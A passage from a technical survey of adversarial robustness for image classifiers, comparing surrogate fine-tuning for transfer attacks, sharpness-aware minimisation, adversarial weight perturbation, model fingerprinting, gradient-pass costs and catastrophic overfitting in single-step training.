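where L is now the average training loss. Drawing many η at every training step would be expensive, so they replace the average with the worst η in the region where the Gaussian density exceeds a threshold. That region is a ball, because the Gaussian has the same spread in every direction. The problem is now the one that SAM solves, with the same worst change, η̂ = ρg/‖g‖, and the same outer gradient, g + Hη̂. A finite difference estimates Hη̂ from the gradient g₂ at θ + γη̂, where γ is small. With g₁ for the gradient at θ, the update follows

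g₁ + (g₂ − g₁)/γ = (1 − 1/γ) · g₁ + (1/γ) · g₂

This is Zhao and colleagues' formula with α = 1/γ. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues use ρ = 1 and compute the second gradient at a distance of 0.1, so γ = 0.1, α = 10 and the update is 10g₂ − 9g₁. Zhao and colleagues found that training deteriorated when α exceeded 1. Such a large α may be usable here because the method starts from a trained network and fine-tunes it for only ten epochs.

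On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 surrogate and ε = 4/255, the success rates in per cent on six other architectures were:

| Surrogate | One sign step, average | I-FGSM, average | I-FGSM, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 30.5 | 43.1 | 12.7 |
| Random sampling | 36.2 | 57.4 | 19.6 |
| Sampling and worst-case fine-tuning | 47.0 | 79.0 | 41.5 |
| The same, with SWAG | 50.7 | 83.4 | 48.9 |

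SWAG estimates how much each parameter should vary from how it moved during fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues justify the worst-case loss as a bound on the average, but this derivation is looser than it looks because the ball over which they take the worst case doesn't contain the random samples. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so a random change with σ = 0.009 has a length of about 30, while the fine-tuning radius on CIFAR-10 without SWAG is 2. The random changes are much longer but reduce accuracy only slightly, because almost none of their length lies along the gradient. Before fine-tuning, the surrogate had a test accuracy of 91.68%, and the worst of 100 random samples had 90.59%.

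The rise from 57.4% to 79.0% also reflects two changes, extra training and the worst-case step. LGV has no worst-case step. It fine-tunes the surrogate with a high, constant learning rate and attacks the parameters collected along the way, and it reached 79.2% in the same test. So on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning that collects varied parameters can do as well as the version without SWAG. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues had a clearer lead over LGV, at 91.3% against 72.3%, but they used SWAG there.

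Varying the parameters of one architecture can also beat using several fixed architectures. On seven ImageNet targets, examples built jointly on four networks of different designs succeeded 46.6% of the time, or 57.5% with a method that reduces the variation between the networks' gradients. Examples built on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 alone succeeded 92.2% of the time.

### Changing the input as well

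The same group extended the method to the input in Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*. Fine-tuning now solves

min over θ of [ max over η and e of L(θ + η, x + e, y) ]

with a separate input change e for each training image. The update gains a term for how the parameter gradient changes with the input, and a third gradient pass estimates it. During the attack, they average over five random parameter changes combined with five random input changes.

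They tested on ImageNet with ε = 8/255 and ten targets, including four vision transformers. Average success rates with a ResNet-50 surrogate were:

| What varies during the attack | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | – |
| Parameters | about 28% | 56.1% |
| Parameters and inputs | 45.1% | 75.2% |

The 28% is the 45.1% minus the 17-point gain that Li and colleagues report from adding input changes. They raised the 45.1% to 56.4% by matching the input changes to the attack's earlier steps. An attacker with no training data can therefore do as well as the attack that fine-tunes and varies only the parameters.

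Varying the input helped most on transformers. When fine-tuning and attack covered both kinds of change, average success over the four transformer targets rose from 25.1% to 58.3%. Over the five convolutional targets, which had less room to improve, it rose from 85.8% to 91.6%. On CIFAR-10, the average rose only from 83.4% to 85.5%.

Li and colleagues note that fine-tuning on perturbed inputs resembles adversarial training. It may therefore help for the same reason as training a surrogate to be slightly robust. They also varied the size of the two worst-case changes, and transfer to ordinary networks improved as the sizes rose from 0 to 0.5 but worsened when the changes were too large. This test is better evidence for the worst-case step than the comparison with LGV, because the fine-tuning stays the same. But against five strongly adversarially trained networks, the extended attack succeeded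 only 13.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the original.

### Surrogates trained with SAM

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* provides the most direct comparison between the parameter-gradient penalty and its substitutes. It trains surrogates in different ways and then attacks each with ordinary PGD. One method adds (λ/2)‖∇_θ L‖² to the training loss and differentiates it by double backpropagation. Others use SAM, an input-gradient penalty, or both together. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, these are the average success rates on four targets at ε = 8/255:

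| How the surrogate was trained | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.1% |
| Direct parameter-gradient penalty | 31.4% |
| SAM | 52.1% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 67.9% |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 78.1% |

Whether SAM or the input penalty does better depends on the dataset. SAM did better in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10 but worse in 21 of 24 on ImageNette. This may be partly because the CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights, while the ImageNette networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

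*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* attributes the success of combining the input penalty with SAM to two separate effects. The input penalty makes the surrogate smoother, so its input gradient stays useful over a longer distance. SAM makes that gradient more like the gradients of other networks. An attack needs both, because a smooth surrogate helps little if its gradient points in the wrong direction for the target model.

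The direct penalty did worst of the regularisation methods on both datasets. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, which aim for a chosen wrong label, it averaged 49.1% at ε = 8/255, compared with 77.7% for SAM. This is surprising if SAM is just an approximation to the penalty that takes less computation. The cause could be that the squared norm's gradient vanishes near a minimum, or that double backpropagation misses the curvature at ReLU's kink, but the experiments don't show which.

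### Random noise and model fingerprints

The owner of a network may also want examples that survive parameter changes, to recognise the network if someone steals it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks*, build inputs to which the owner's network gives unusual labels. The labels should survive pruning, which removes many of a network's weights to make it smaller. Other people's networks should not give the same labels, or the owner would accuse the wrong person.

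For a chosen label l, their RC-examples minimise

L(θ + Δ, x, l), with each entry of Δ drawn at random between −δ and δ

The search starts from random pixels and uses PGD, with new parameter noise as it proceeds. Averaging ten gradients per step makes the examples more robust. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues tested the basic version on the original network after pruning 95% of its weights, and on 20 networks of the same architecture trained from different random weights. These are the shares of examples that received the chosen label:

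| Noise δ | Pruned network | Separately trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 69% | 74% |
| 0.03 | 80% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 94% |
| 0.07 | 98% | 96% |

The last column is direct evidence that random parameter noise improves transfer to independently trained networks, which is useful to an attacker but a failure for fingerprinting. However, these inputs have no original image to stay close to, so transfer is much easier than in an ordinary attack.

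Adversarial examples that tolerate parameter changes don't always transfer to other networks. Wang and colleagues added a filter that removes the broad, smooth patterns in an image and leaves fine detail. With δ = 0.01 and a moderate filter, 69% of examples still survived 95% pruning, the same share as without the filter, but transfer fell from 74% to 31%. So an example can withstand large changes to one network's weights and still depend on details that other networks don't share. An attacker who lowers parameter sensitivity may also need to control the kind of pattern.

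### Comparing across papers

The closest comparison between preparing a surrogate and penalising the input for each image comes from two separate papers. Wu and colleagues, who tested the input penalty (GNP), and the first Bayesian paper both used a ResNet-50 surrogate, ε = 8/255 and the same ten target architectures. Their I-FGSM baselines had almost the same success rate, at 27.5% and 27.7%. GNP reached 54.0% and the fine-tuned Bayesian surrogate reached 91.3%. Much of that gap may come from the Bayesian method's training data, which GNP doesn't use.

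Preparation also takes a lot of computation per image unless the attacker has many images. Ten epochs over ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, with two gradients each, take about 26 million gradient passes. That is about 5,100 passes for each of the 5,000 images that Li and colleagues attacked, compared with 200 for the GNP attack. The attacker would need about 130,000 images to bring preparation below 200 passes per image. The extended Bayesian attack then takes another 1,250 passes per image (50 steps with 25 combinations of parameters and inputs), about three times as many as PGN.

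An attacker who uses several surrogates has to prepare each one. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* limited its comparison with the Bayesian attack to two surrogate architectures, partly because fine-tuning all five would have added too much training.

Success rates from papers with different targets are weak evidence of which attack is better. The original Bayesian attack scored 91.3% on its first set of ImageNet targets and 56.1% on the later set with transformers, at the same ε and with the same surrogate architecture. PGN's results above use ε = 16/255, twice as large, so they aren't comparable with either figure. Even attacks in the same table can use very different amounts of computation, such as 10 gradient passes for MI and 3,400 for RAP.

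The best evidence favours using both input and parameter changes. Input changes improved the Bayesian attack with and without fine-tuning, combining SAM with an input penalty beat either alone on ImageNette, and AWT improved on PGN by adding parameter changes. None of these tests used equal computation and tuning for the two kinds of change, so they don't show which matters more.

The evidence comparing worst-case with average changes is weaker. PGN's advantage over RAP favours averaging, but that comparison covers only input changes, and the two methods use very different neighbourhoods. In parameter space, Li and colleagues use the worst change to train the surrogate and random changes to attack it, so their results can't rank the two. A direct test would build adversarial examples on one fixed surrogate, using either random parameter changes or the worst change for each image, with the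 same number of gradient passes.

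## What does the same construction do for a model that is being defended?

A defender can use the same min-max step to keep a network's loss on adversarial examples low when its parameters change slightly. Adversarial Weight Perturbation (AWP) does this by adding a worst-case parameter change to adversarial training. In 2020 it gave the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, largely because it prevents a form of overfitting. The leading training methods of 2026 seem to deal with that overfitting mainly by using more images.

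### Robust overfitting

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports robust overfitting in a PreAct ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The training attack was ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255, and the learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at epoch 103, just after the first drop, and then declined, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. By the end, it was 84% on training images and 43% on test images, the gap described earlier.

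The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the network as it was around the peak. That avoids the decline but gives up half of the training, and at that point the network resisted attack on only about 60% of its training images. The usual remedies for overfitting, which were penalising the size of the weights, blending pairs of images and masking out patches, did no better than early stopping.

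### Two worst cases at once

AWP replaces the adversarial training problem with

min over θ of max over η of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ within ε of x of L(θ + η, x′, y) ]

where every layer l has its own limit on the parameter change, ‖η_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖. Each image gets its own worst x′, and all the images share one worst η. For each batch, AWP makes three updates, starting from η = 0:

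1. Take ten PGD steps on every image, using the network at θ + η.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the parameters. In each layer, move η_l along that layer's gradient g_l by a distance proportional to ‖θ_l‖, and shrink η_l if it exceeds the limit.
3. Compute the gradient again at θ + η, take the training step from there, and subtract η.

The third update leaves the parameters at θ − r · ∇_θ L(θ + η), where r is the learning rate. Updates 2 and 3 together are therefore a SAM step on adversarial examples, with a separate radius for each layer.

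The first two updates can alternate several times, but by default AWP runs each once, with a single step for η. This adds about 8% to the training time. PGD runs while η is still zero, so it attacks the unperturbed network. The resulting x′ may not be the worst input for the network at θ + η, so the default method solves the double maximisation only approximately.

### One parameter change for the whole batch

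An input change affects the loss on one image, but a parameter change affects the loss on all of them. AWP therefore looks for the single η that most increases the average loss over the batch. Strictly, the maximisations over the inputs and over η can be done in either order, because both maximise the same average, although the AWP paper says they can't be exchanged. Moving the search for η inside the average would change the problem, because each image would then get its own η.

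To first order, a shared change of length ρ adds ρ times the norm of the average gradient. Separate changes would add ρ times the average of the norms, which is never smaller. For example, the small classifier with θ = (2, −1) misclassifies two adversarial inputs by the same margin: (0.4, 1.1) with label +1, and (0.9, 1.5) with label −1. Their parameter gradients are (−0.230, −0.632) and (0.517, 0.862), with an average length of 0.839. Because the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, their average has a length of only 0.184.

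A shared change therefore penalises only the sensitivity that the images have in common. It also needs much less compute, because separate changes would require a different set of parameters for every image in the batch. This choice doesn't arise when AWT generates an attack, because it retunes the surrogate for one image at a time.

### A limit for each layer

AWP limits the change in each layer relative to the size of that layer's weights. It does this partly because weights typically differ in size from layer to layer, so no single radius suits them all. A fixed radius would also treat two rescaled versions of the same network very differently, a problem that affects SAM.

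The relative limit solves this. To first order, AWP adds the penalty

γ · (‖θ₁‖‖g₁‖ + ‖θ₂‖‖g₂‖ + …)

with one term for each layer. Rescaling a layer multiplies ‖θ_l‖ and divides ‖g_l‖ by the same factor, so the product stays the same. In the two-layer network that outputs θ₁θ₂, the parameters (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give a penalty of 2γ if the loss has a slope of 1. With γ = 0.1, the worst change raises the output by 21% in both cases.

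### The generalisation bound

The theoretical argument for AWP is a PAC-Bayes bound, a kind of guarantee about networks with random noise in their parameters. Let R(θ) be the share of training images that the network gets wrong for at least one allowed x′. Let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every parameter, and let P be a distribution over parameters, centred at zero, that doesn't depend on the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training images, the expected robust error of the noisy network on new data is at most

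R(θ) + [ average over u of R(θ + u) − R(θ) ] + 4√( (KL + ln(2n/δ)) / n )

KL measures how far the distribution of θ + u is from P. The middle term measures how much parameter noise raises the training error. The AWP paper sets σ = c‖θ‖, which makes the last term constant. It also replaces the average over u with the worst case, and AWP minimises this worst case.

The bound gives little support at the noise levels AWP uses. With a ResNet-18's 11 million parameters, the noise u is typically about 3,300σ long. For it to stay within the ball that AWP searches at γ = 0.005, c must be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The KL divergence is then 1/(2c²) (the paper prints 1/(2c)), or about 2 × 10¹¹. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the last term of the bound is more than 8,000, although the error rate being bounded can't exceed 1.

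More noise makes the last term smaller, but the random draws then fall far outside the ball, so the worst case inside it no longer limits their average. Setting σ from the trained weights also makes P depend on the data, so the theorem doesn't apply without a further correction. The bound is better understood as motivation for the method than as an explanation of its results.

### Results in 2020

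The first experiments used the PreAct ResNet-18 with γ = 0.01. These are robust accuracies in per cent against 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255, at the best epoch and at the last (SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers):

| Dataset | Adversarial training, best | Adversarial training, last | With AWP, best | With AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.4 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8 | 44.4 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
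| CIFAR-100 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 30.7 | 30.3 |

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised the final accuracy by 10.3 points, but early stopping alone would have recovered 8.4 of them. With both networks stopped at their best epoch, AWP's advantage was 2.6 points. Accuracy with AWP fell only 0.7 points after its peak, so the choice of stopping point matters much less.

A second set of experiments added AWP to five training methods on CIFAR-10, using wide residual networks and γ = 0.005. TRADES combines the ordinary loss on normal images with a penalty for giving different outputs on x and x′. MART puts extra weight on misclassified images. The pre-training method starts from a network trained on other data, and RST adds unlabelled images that an ordinary network has labelled. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, three of which use gradients while the fourth only queries the network:

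| Method | Robust, without AWP | Robust, with AWP | Normal images, without AWP | Normal images, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60 | 54.04 | 86.07 | 85.57 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 56.17 | 84.65 | 85.36 |
| MART | 51.10 | 54.23 | 84.17 | 84.43 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 | 57.39 | 87.89 | 88.33 |
| RST | 59.53 | 60.05 | 89.69 | 88.25 |

AWP helped every method, by 3.1 points for TRADES but only 0.5 for RST, which also lost 1.4 points on normal images. Only RST trained on a large set of extra images throughout. Extra data reduces overfitting by itself, which may be why AWP helped RST less. All these figures come from the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, which slightly inflates the absolute numbers in both columns.

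### Random noise and oversized changes

For defence, the AWP paper compares worst-case and random parameter changes directly, using the same network and training method, and the worst-case changes work much better. The published comparisons for attacks are inconclusive on this question.

On an already trained network, random changes clearly raised the adversarial loss only at γ = 1, where the change is as large as the weights. A worst-case change with γ = 0.005 raised it much more. Training with random changes made the loss flatter only from about γ = 0.6, and at γ = 1 it was about as flat as with AWP at 0.005. Random noise therefore had to be 120 to 200 times larger to have a similar effect.

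Noise of that size also damages training. Random changes barely affected robust accuracy on test images up to γ = 0.3, but from γ = 0.6 that accuracy fell because the network could no longer fit its training images well.

As in the Bayesian attack, almost none of the noise lies along the gradient, with a typical cosine of about 1/3,300.

AWP can also be too strong. Both plain adversarial training and TRADES improved clearly with γ between 0.001 and 0.005. At γ = 0.02, plain adversarial training with AWP had the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test accuracy, but robust accuracy was lower on both the training and test images.

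### SAM without adversarial examples

AWP combines adversarial examples with worst-case parameters. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, asked what the parameter change can do alone. They trained networks with SAM on normal images and then attacked them. These are accuracies in per cent for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, against AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit of 32/255:

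| Training | Normal images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SGD | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial training, limit 128/255 | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial training, limit 16/255 | 74.3 | 57.9 |

SAM gains 14 points over plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The paper's introduction emphasises a larger rise, from 3.4% to 25.4%, but that is relative to Adam, the weaker of the two standard optimisers. Unlike adversarial training, SAM also improved accuracy on normal images.

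The introduction also contrasts SAM's 78.7% accuracy on normal images with the 64.2% of an adversarially trained network, but that network was trained against changes four times as large as those in the test. The last row gives a fairer comparison. The network trained against weak attacks was only 4.4 points less accurate than SAM on normal images and resisted attack more than twice as often.

The test attack is also very weak. A change of length 32/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, alters each by about 0.6 of a brightness level. An earlier version of the work, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), includes somewhat stronger attacks. When the attacker could change each value by up to 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 13.6% to 28.3%. At 2/255, SAM raised accuracy from 1.7% to only 6.5%, while networks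 adversarially trained at that strength reached 50.6%. The usual test for CIFAR allows 8/255, where SAM alone would probably offer almost no protection.

The benefit also varied between networks. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found a gain over SGD of 11.9 points for the PreAct ResNet-18, 2.4 for a wide residual network and 2.9 for a vision transformer. SAM also helped a text classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One word-substitution attack succeeded 17.1% of the time after SAM and 22.7% after ordinary training, while accuracy on normal reviews was almost the same.

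### Why parameter changes might protect against input changes

Zhang and colleagues start from a single linear layer, z = Wx. Changing the input by d gives Wx + Wd, and changing the weights by D gives Wx + Dx. Both changes shift the layer's output, so a network that tolerates one might tolerate the other. But W amplifies some input directions far more than others, and an attacker exploits those directions. The term Dx doesn't contain W, so SAM doesn't particularly train the network against the shifts that an attacker can produce most easily.

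They then analyse a toy classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and small changes can't flip its sign. Another n features are noisy, with mean μy and variance 1, where μ is small. They are useful together, but an attacker can push all of them the wrong way. A linear classifier is more robust if it relies more on the first feature, which Zhang and colleagues measure by W, now the first feature's weight divided by the sum of the others. The best values are

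ordinary training: W = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nμ)

adversarial training: W = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2n(μ − ε))

SAM with a small radius ρ: about (1 + ⅔ρ²) times the ordinary value

All three follow from minimising the error rate. SAM and adversarial training both increase W, but by very different amounts. With p = 0.9, n = 100 and μ = 0.1, ordinary training gives W = 0.11. Adversarial training with ε = 0.05 doubles it. SAM with a radius of 0.05 raises it by less than 0.2%, and would need a radius of about 1.2 to double it, which is too large for the approximation to hold.

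The two limits apply to different things, so setting them to the same number doesn't make them equally strong. A linear classifier also makes the same decisions when all its weights double, so the effect of a given ρ depends on how the weights are scaled. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't carry over directly to networks with several layers. The analysis shows that SAM can favour robust features in principle, but the effect in this example is too small to explain much of a 14-point gain.

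### Robust accuracy in 2026

AWP's best result with extra data, 60.05% on CIFAR-10, led the AutoAttack rankings in 2020. The main ranking is now RobustBench, a public leaderboard that also uses AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists its 186 adversarially trained models, of which the newest dates from 2024. These are the leaders when the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε:

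| Dataset | ε | Robust accuracy | Normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The CIFAR-10 record has risen by about 15 points since AWP. All three leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's features after training. Robust models are still less accurate on normal images, where the CIFAR-10 leader is 5.9 points behind the best ordinary classifier and the ImageNet leader is 12.2 points behind.

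Much of the progress came from data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe the leading recipe as adversarial training, usually with the TRADES loss, on millions of images made by a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They call this arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far and count AWP among the earlier remedies. With 20 million generated images and 2,400 epochs, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 67.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.05% for RST with AWP on the same architecture.

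Huang and colleagues improve the recipe by training the classifier's internal features to resemble those of the diffusion model. With 50 million generated images, this raised a vision transformer from 71.3% to 72.0%. Their description of the recipe covers the loss, attack, generated images and feature matching, but no worst-case parameter step. This fits the small gain AWP gave RST. A direct test would add AWP to training on tens of millions of generated images, where there may be little overfitting left to prevent.

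Parameter perturbation is still used where data or training time is limited. *SAFE* (2026) applies AWP, with the same layer-wise limit, to a brain-computer interface model that several devices train together without pooling their users' recordings.

*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) adapts AWP to fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its method, GRACE, freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. The worst-case change takes the same form. Its rank, which limits how many independent directions it can cover, is higher in layers where the estimated curvature is larger.

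Adding this term to ordinary fine-tuning raised average adversarial accuracy from 8.2% to 17.2%, and choosing the rank by layer raised it to 22.2%. The second increase is better evidence that the choice of parameter change matters, because the first could also come from the adversarial images that the term introduces. TeCoA, a comparable adversarial fine-tuning method without parameter changes, reached 22.5%, but its accuracy on normal ImageNet images was 60.0%, compared with 72.5% for fine-tuning with the adaptive term. Chopra and colleagues' method has a separate loss on normal images, which may explain some of that difference.

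### Fingerprints that survive fine-tuning

In the uses above, the parameter change is only a mathematical device. When a company distributes an image-generating model, however, users can change its parameters by fine-tuning their copies. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst-case step to protect a fingerprint against such changes.

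Their method gives each user's copy a different 48-bit code. The part of the model that turns its internal representation into pixels hides the code in every image, and a separate network reads it back. If an unauthorised copy appears online, its images reveal whose copy it came from. During training, the developer minimises

image loss + fingerprint loss at θ + fingerprint loss at θ + βg

where g is the gradient of the fingerprint loss and β = 0.05. The image loss keeps the pictures close to the originals. The two fingerprint terms have equal weight, so together they are twice Zhao and colleagues' mixture with α = ½. As in AWT, the uphill step has no fixed length. Fei and colleagues note that the theory calls for a fixed length but found that this simpler version worked well.

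They then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps without the fingerprint loss, as a user might. The reader still recovered more than 90% of the bits, whereas guessing would give 50%. When training had left out the worst-case term, it recovered about 7% fewer, which would put the average close to the method's threshold for accepting a match, at least 85% of the bits agreeing.

The worst-case term doesn't help when two users average the parameters of their copies. The reader then recovers only about 75% of either user's bits, because averaging mixes the two codes. Fei and colleagues use a different defence against this, reordering and rescaling some of the parameters in each copy in ways that cancel out within that copy. When two users average their copies, the changes no longer cancel, and the averaged model produces badly degraded images.

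## How many inner and outer steps are worth their cost?

In adversarial training, one worst-case parameter step takes little compute, and a second adds almost no benefit. Training with a single input step can fail completely, although in one experiment three steps worked nearly as well as forty. For an attacker, retuning a surrogate takes little compute per iteration compared with the sampling that strong attacks already do, but it has to be repeated for every image.

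### Counting in gradient passes

The steps of each algorithm give these totals for one training update on one batch:

| Method | Gradient passes | With K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 | 1 |
| SAM | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial training with K input steps | K + 1 | 11 |
| AWP with K input steps | K + 2 | 12 |

These figures count passes and don't measure running time. By this count, AWP adds one pass to eleven, an increase of about 9%, which is close to the 8% that *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports.

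The counts overestimate the compute for an input step by treating it as a full pass. An attack doesn't use the weight gradients, so an input step needs only two of the three matrix multiplications per layer. Finlay and Oberman's timings fit this well. Their seven-step adversarial training took 5.2 to 5.9 times as long as normal training, so each attack step took 0.6 to 0.7 times as long as a normal training step.

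Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed a small convolutional network on MNIST handwritten digits. An epoch with K input steps took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, so each input step took about half as long as a plain training step. If each input step instead counts as two thirds of a pass, ten-step adversarial training takes 7.7 passes and AWP adds 13%. AWP's reported overhead is lower, perhaps because its code also computed weight gradients during the attack and discarded them.

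A parameter step adds relatively little computation only when there are many input steps. By the simple count, it adds 9% at K = 10, 25% at K = 3 and 50% at K = 1.

### What retuning costs an attacker

In each iteration, AWT computes two parameter gradients, each on both the adversarial example and the original image, which takes four single-image passes. The input step takes 40, two at each of 20 random points. Retuning therefore adds about 10%, so a ten-iteration attack takes 440 passes per image compared with PGN's 400. With 440 passes, PGN could sample 22 random points per iteration instead of 20, but it's hard to believe that this would match the 9.4 points that AWT gained on transformers with a ResNet-50 surrogate.

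Retuning increases computation by a much larger factor for an attack that doesn't sample. DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image, needs one input pass per iteration, so retuning raises its total from 10 passes to 50. An attacker could instead use those 50 passes to average five random resizings per iteration. Chen and colleagues compared DIM with and without retuning, but not with equal computation.

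Counting passes also leaves out the extra memory and memory reads needed when each image has its own surrogate parameters. An ordinary attack can run 100 images through one copy of the network at once, but AWT would need 100 retuned copies. Each ResNet-50 copy takes about 102 MB at 4 bytes per parameter, so the set takes about 10 GB, and the hardware has to read every copy separately.

Attacking one image at a time avoids the copies. The 20 random points can still run as a batch, but only after both retuning passes finish. Each iteration then has four passes in sequence instead of two. On a processor with spare capacity, retuning might therefore nearly double the running time while adding only 10% to the arithmetic.

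A third option is to retune one surrogate for a whole batch. This avoids the extra copies but, like AWP's shared parameter change, mostly addresses sensitivity that the images have in common.

### One parameter step or several

The AWP paper varied the number of steps using a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With ten input steps and one parameter step, robust accuracy against 20-step PGD was 55.4%. Five or ten parameter steps gave almost the same result but raised the number of passes from 12 to 16 or 21. The paper also found that alternating between the input and parameter searches two or three times, which takes 23 or 34 passes, helped only slightly. Chen and Zhou similarly found that extra uphill steps didn't improve accuracy for SAM on normal images.

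Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, derive a condition that helps explain this. They study changes to the input, but the argument carries over to parameters. The condition concerns the search described earlier for SAM, which repeatedly turns η to match the gradient at θ + η. According to their analysis, the repetition converges if

2ρ‖H‖ / ‖g‖ < 1

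where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in the ball. When this ratio is small, the gradient barely turns within the ball and the first step already points in nearly the right direction. For the quadratic loss used earlier, with curvatures 4 and 1 and a gradient of length 4.123, the ratio at ρ = 0.1 is 0.19. The one-step direction there was less than a degree from the true worst direction.

AWP limits its weight perturbation to 0.5% of the L2 norm of each layer's weights in most experiments. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 can change each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by up to 8/255, which gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 1.74. A mid-grey image has a norm of 27.7, so the attack can change it by about 6%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the input search covers a much larger region relative to the size of what it perturbs.

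The two searches also have different purposes, which probably matters more. People will attack the finished network with strong input searches, so a weak x′ during training leaves it vulnerable. Nobody will attack the parameters, so if η falls short of the worst case, the training is just regularised a little less, and a slightly larger radius may make up for it.

### Single-step training and its collapse

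One input step can also be enough when the ball is small. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single sign step of size ε, so adversarial training with it needs only two passes. Mehouachi and Jabari trained a WideResNet-28-10 this way on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy against AutoAttack was 74.7% at ε = 2/255 and 61.6% at 4/255. At 8/255 it was zero, though the network still classified 84.9% of normal images correctly.

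This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network suddenly stops resisting multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack used in training. It is much more abrupt than the robust overfitting that AWP reduces.

If its loss is curved, a network can resist a single attack step but fail against several. Suppose that a fraction t of the full sign step raises the loss by 4t(1 − t). The slope at the start is 4, so a first-order estimate predicts that the full step will raise the loss by 4. The full step (t = 1) in fact leaves the loss unchanged, while half a step raises it by 1. Training on the full step therefore adds no loss for the network to reduce, but PGD's small steps can stop near the peak.

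Mehouachi and Jabari link the collapse to the sign operation. A sign step moves every pixel value by the full ε, however small its gradient. They measure how widely the gradient is spread with

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

where g is now the input gradient, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute entries and ‖g‖₂ is its length. PR₁ is 1 when a single entry contains the whole gradient and equals the number of entries, d, when all have the same size. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the sign step is √(PR₁/d). If only about 30 of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values matter, the angle is 84 degrees, and most of the sign step's length goes into directions where the gradient gives almost no guidance.

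In their experiments, PR₁ fell sharply just as the collapse began, and training with Euclidean steps didn't collapse. SAM and AWP also take Euclidean steps, so they avoid this problem. But the Euclidean input attack was also much shorter, with a total length of 32/255, compared with about 443/255 for a sign step at 8/255. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of distance.

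### Remedies for the collapse

The simplest remedy is to add random noise to the image before taking the sign step. RS-FGSM does this and then clips the result to the allowed range. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and skips the clipping. Noise adds no gradient passes, but it isn't always enough. RS-FGSM has 35.8% accuracy against AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 in one of Mehouachi and Jabari's tables, but 0% against PGD at the same ε in another. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so these figures must come from different training runs, one of which collapsed.

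GradAlign penalises disagreement between the input gradients at nearby points, which discourages curvature in the loss. Minimising that penalty requires double backpropagation, and GradAlign takes nearly three times as long as plain FGSM training.

FAST-BAT, a 2022 method, changes the form of the problem. It gives the attack its own objective, the first-order rise in the loss minus a penalty on the squared length of the change. With g for the input gradient at x, the solution is an ordinary gradient step without the sign:

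x′ = Π[x + αg]

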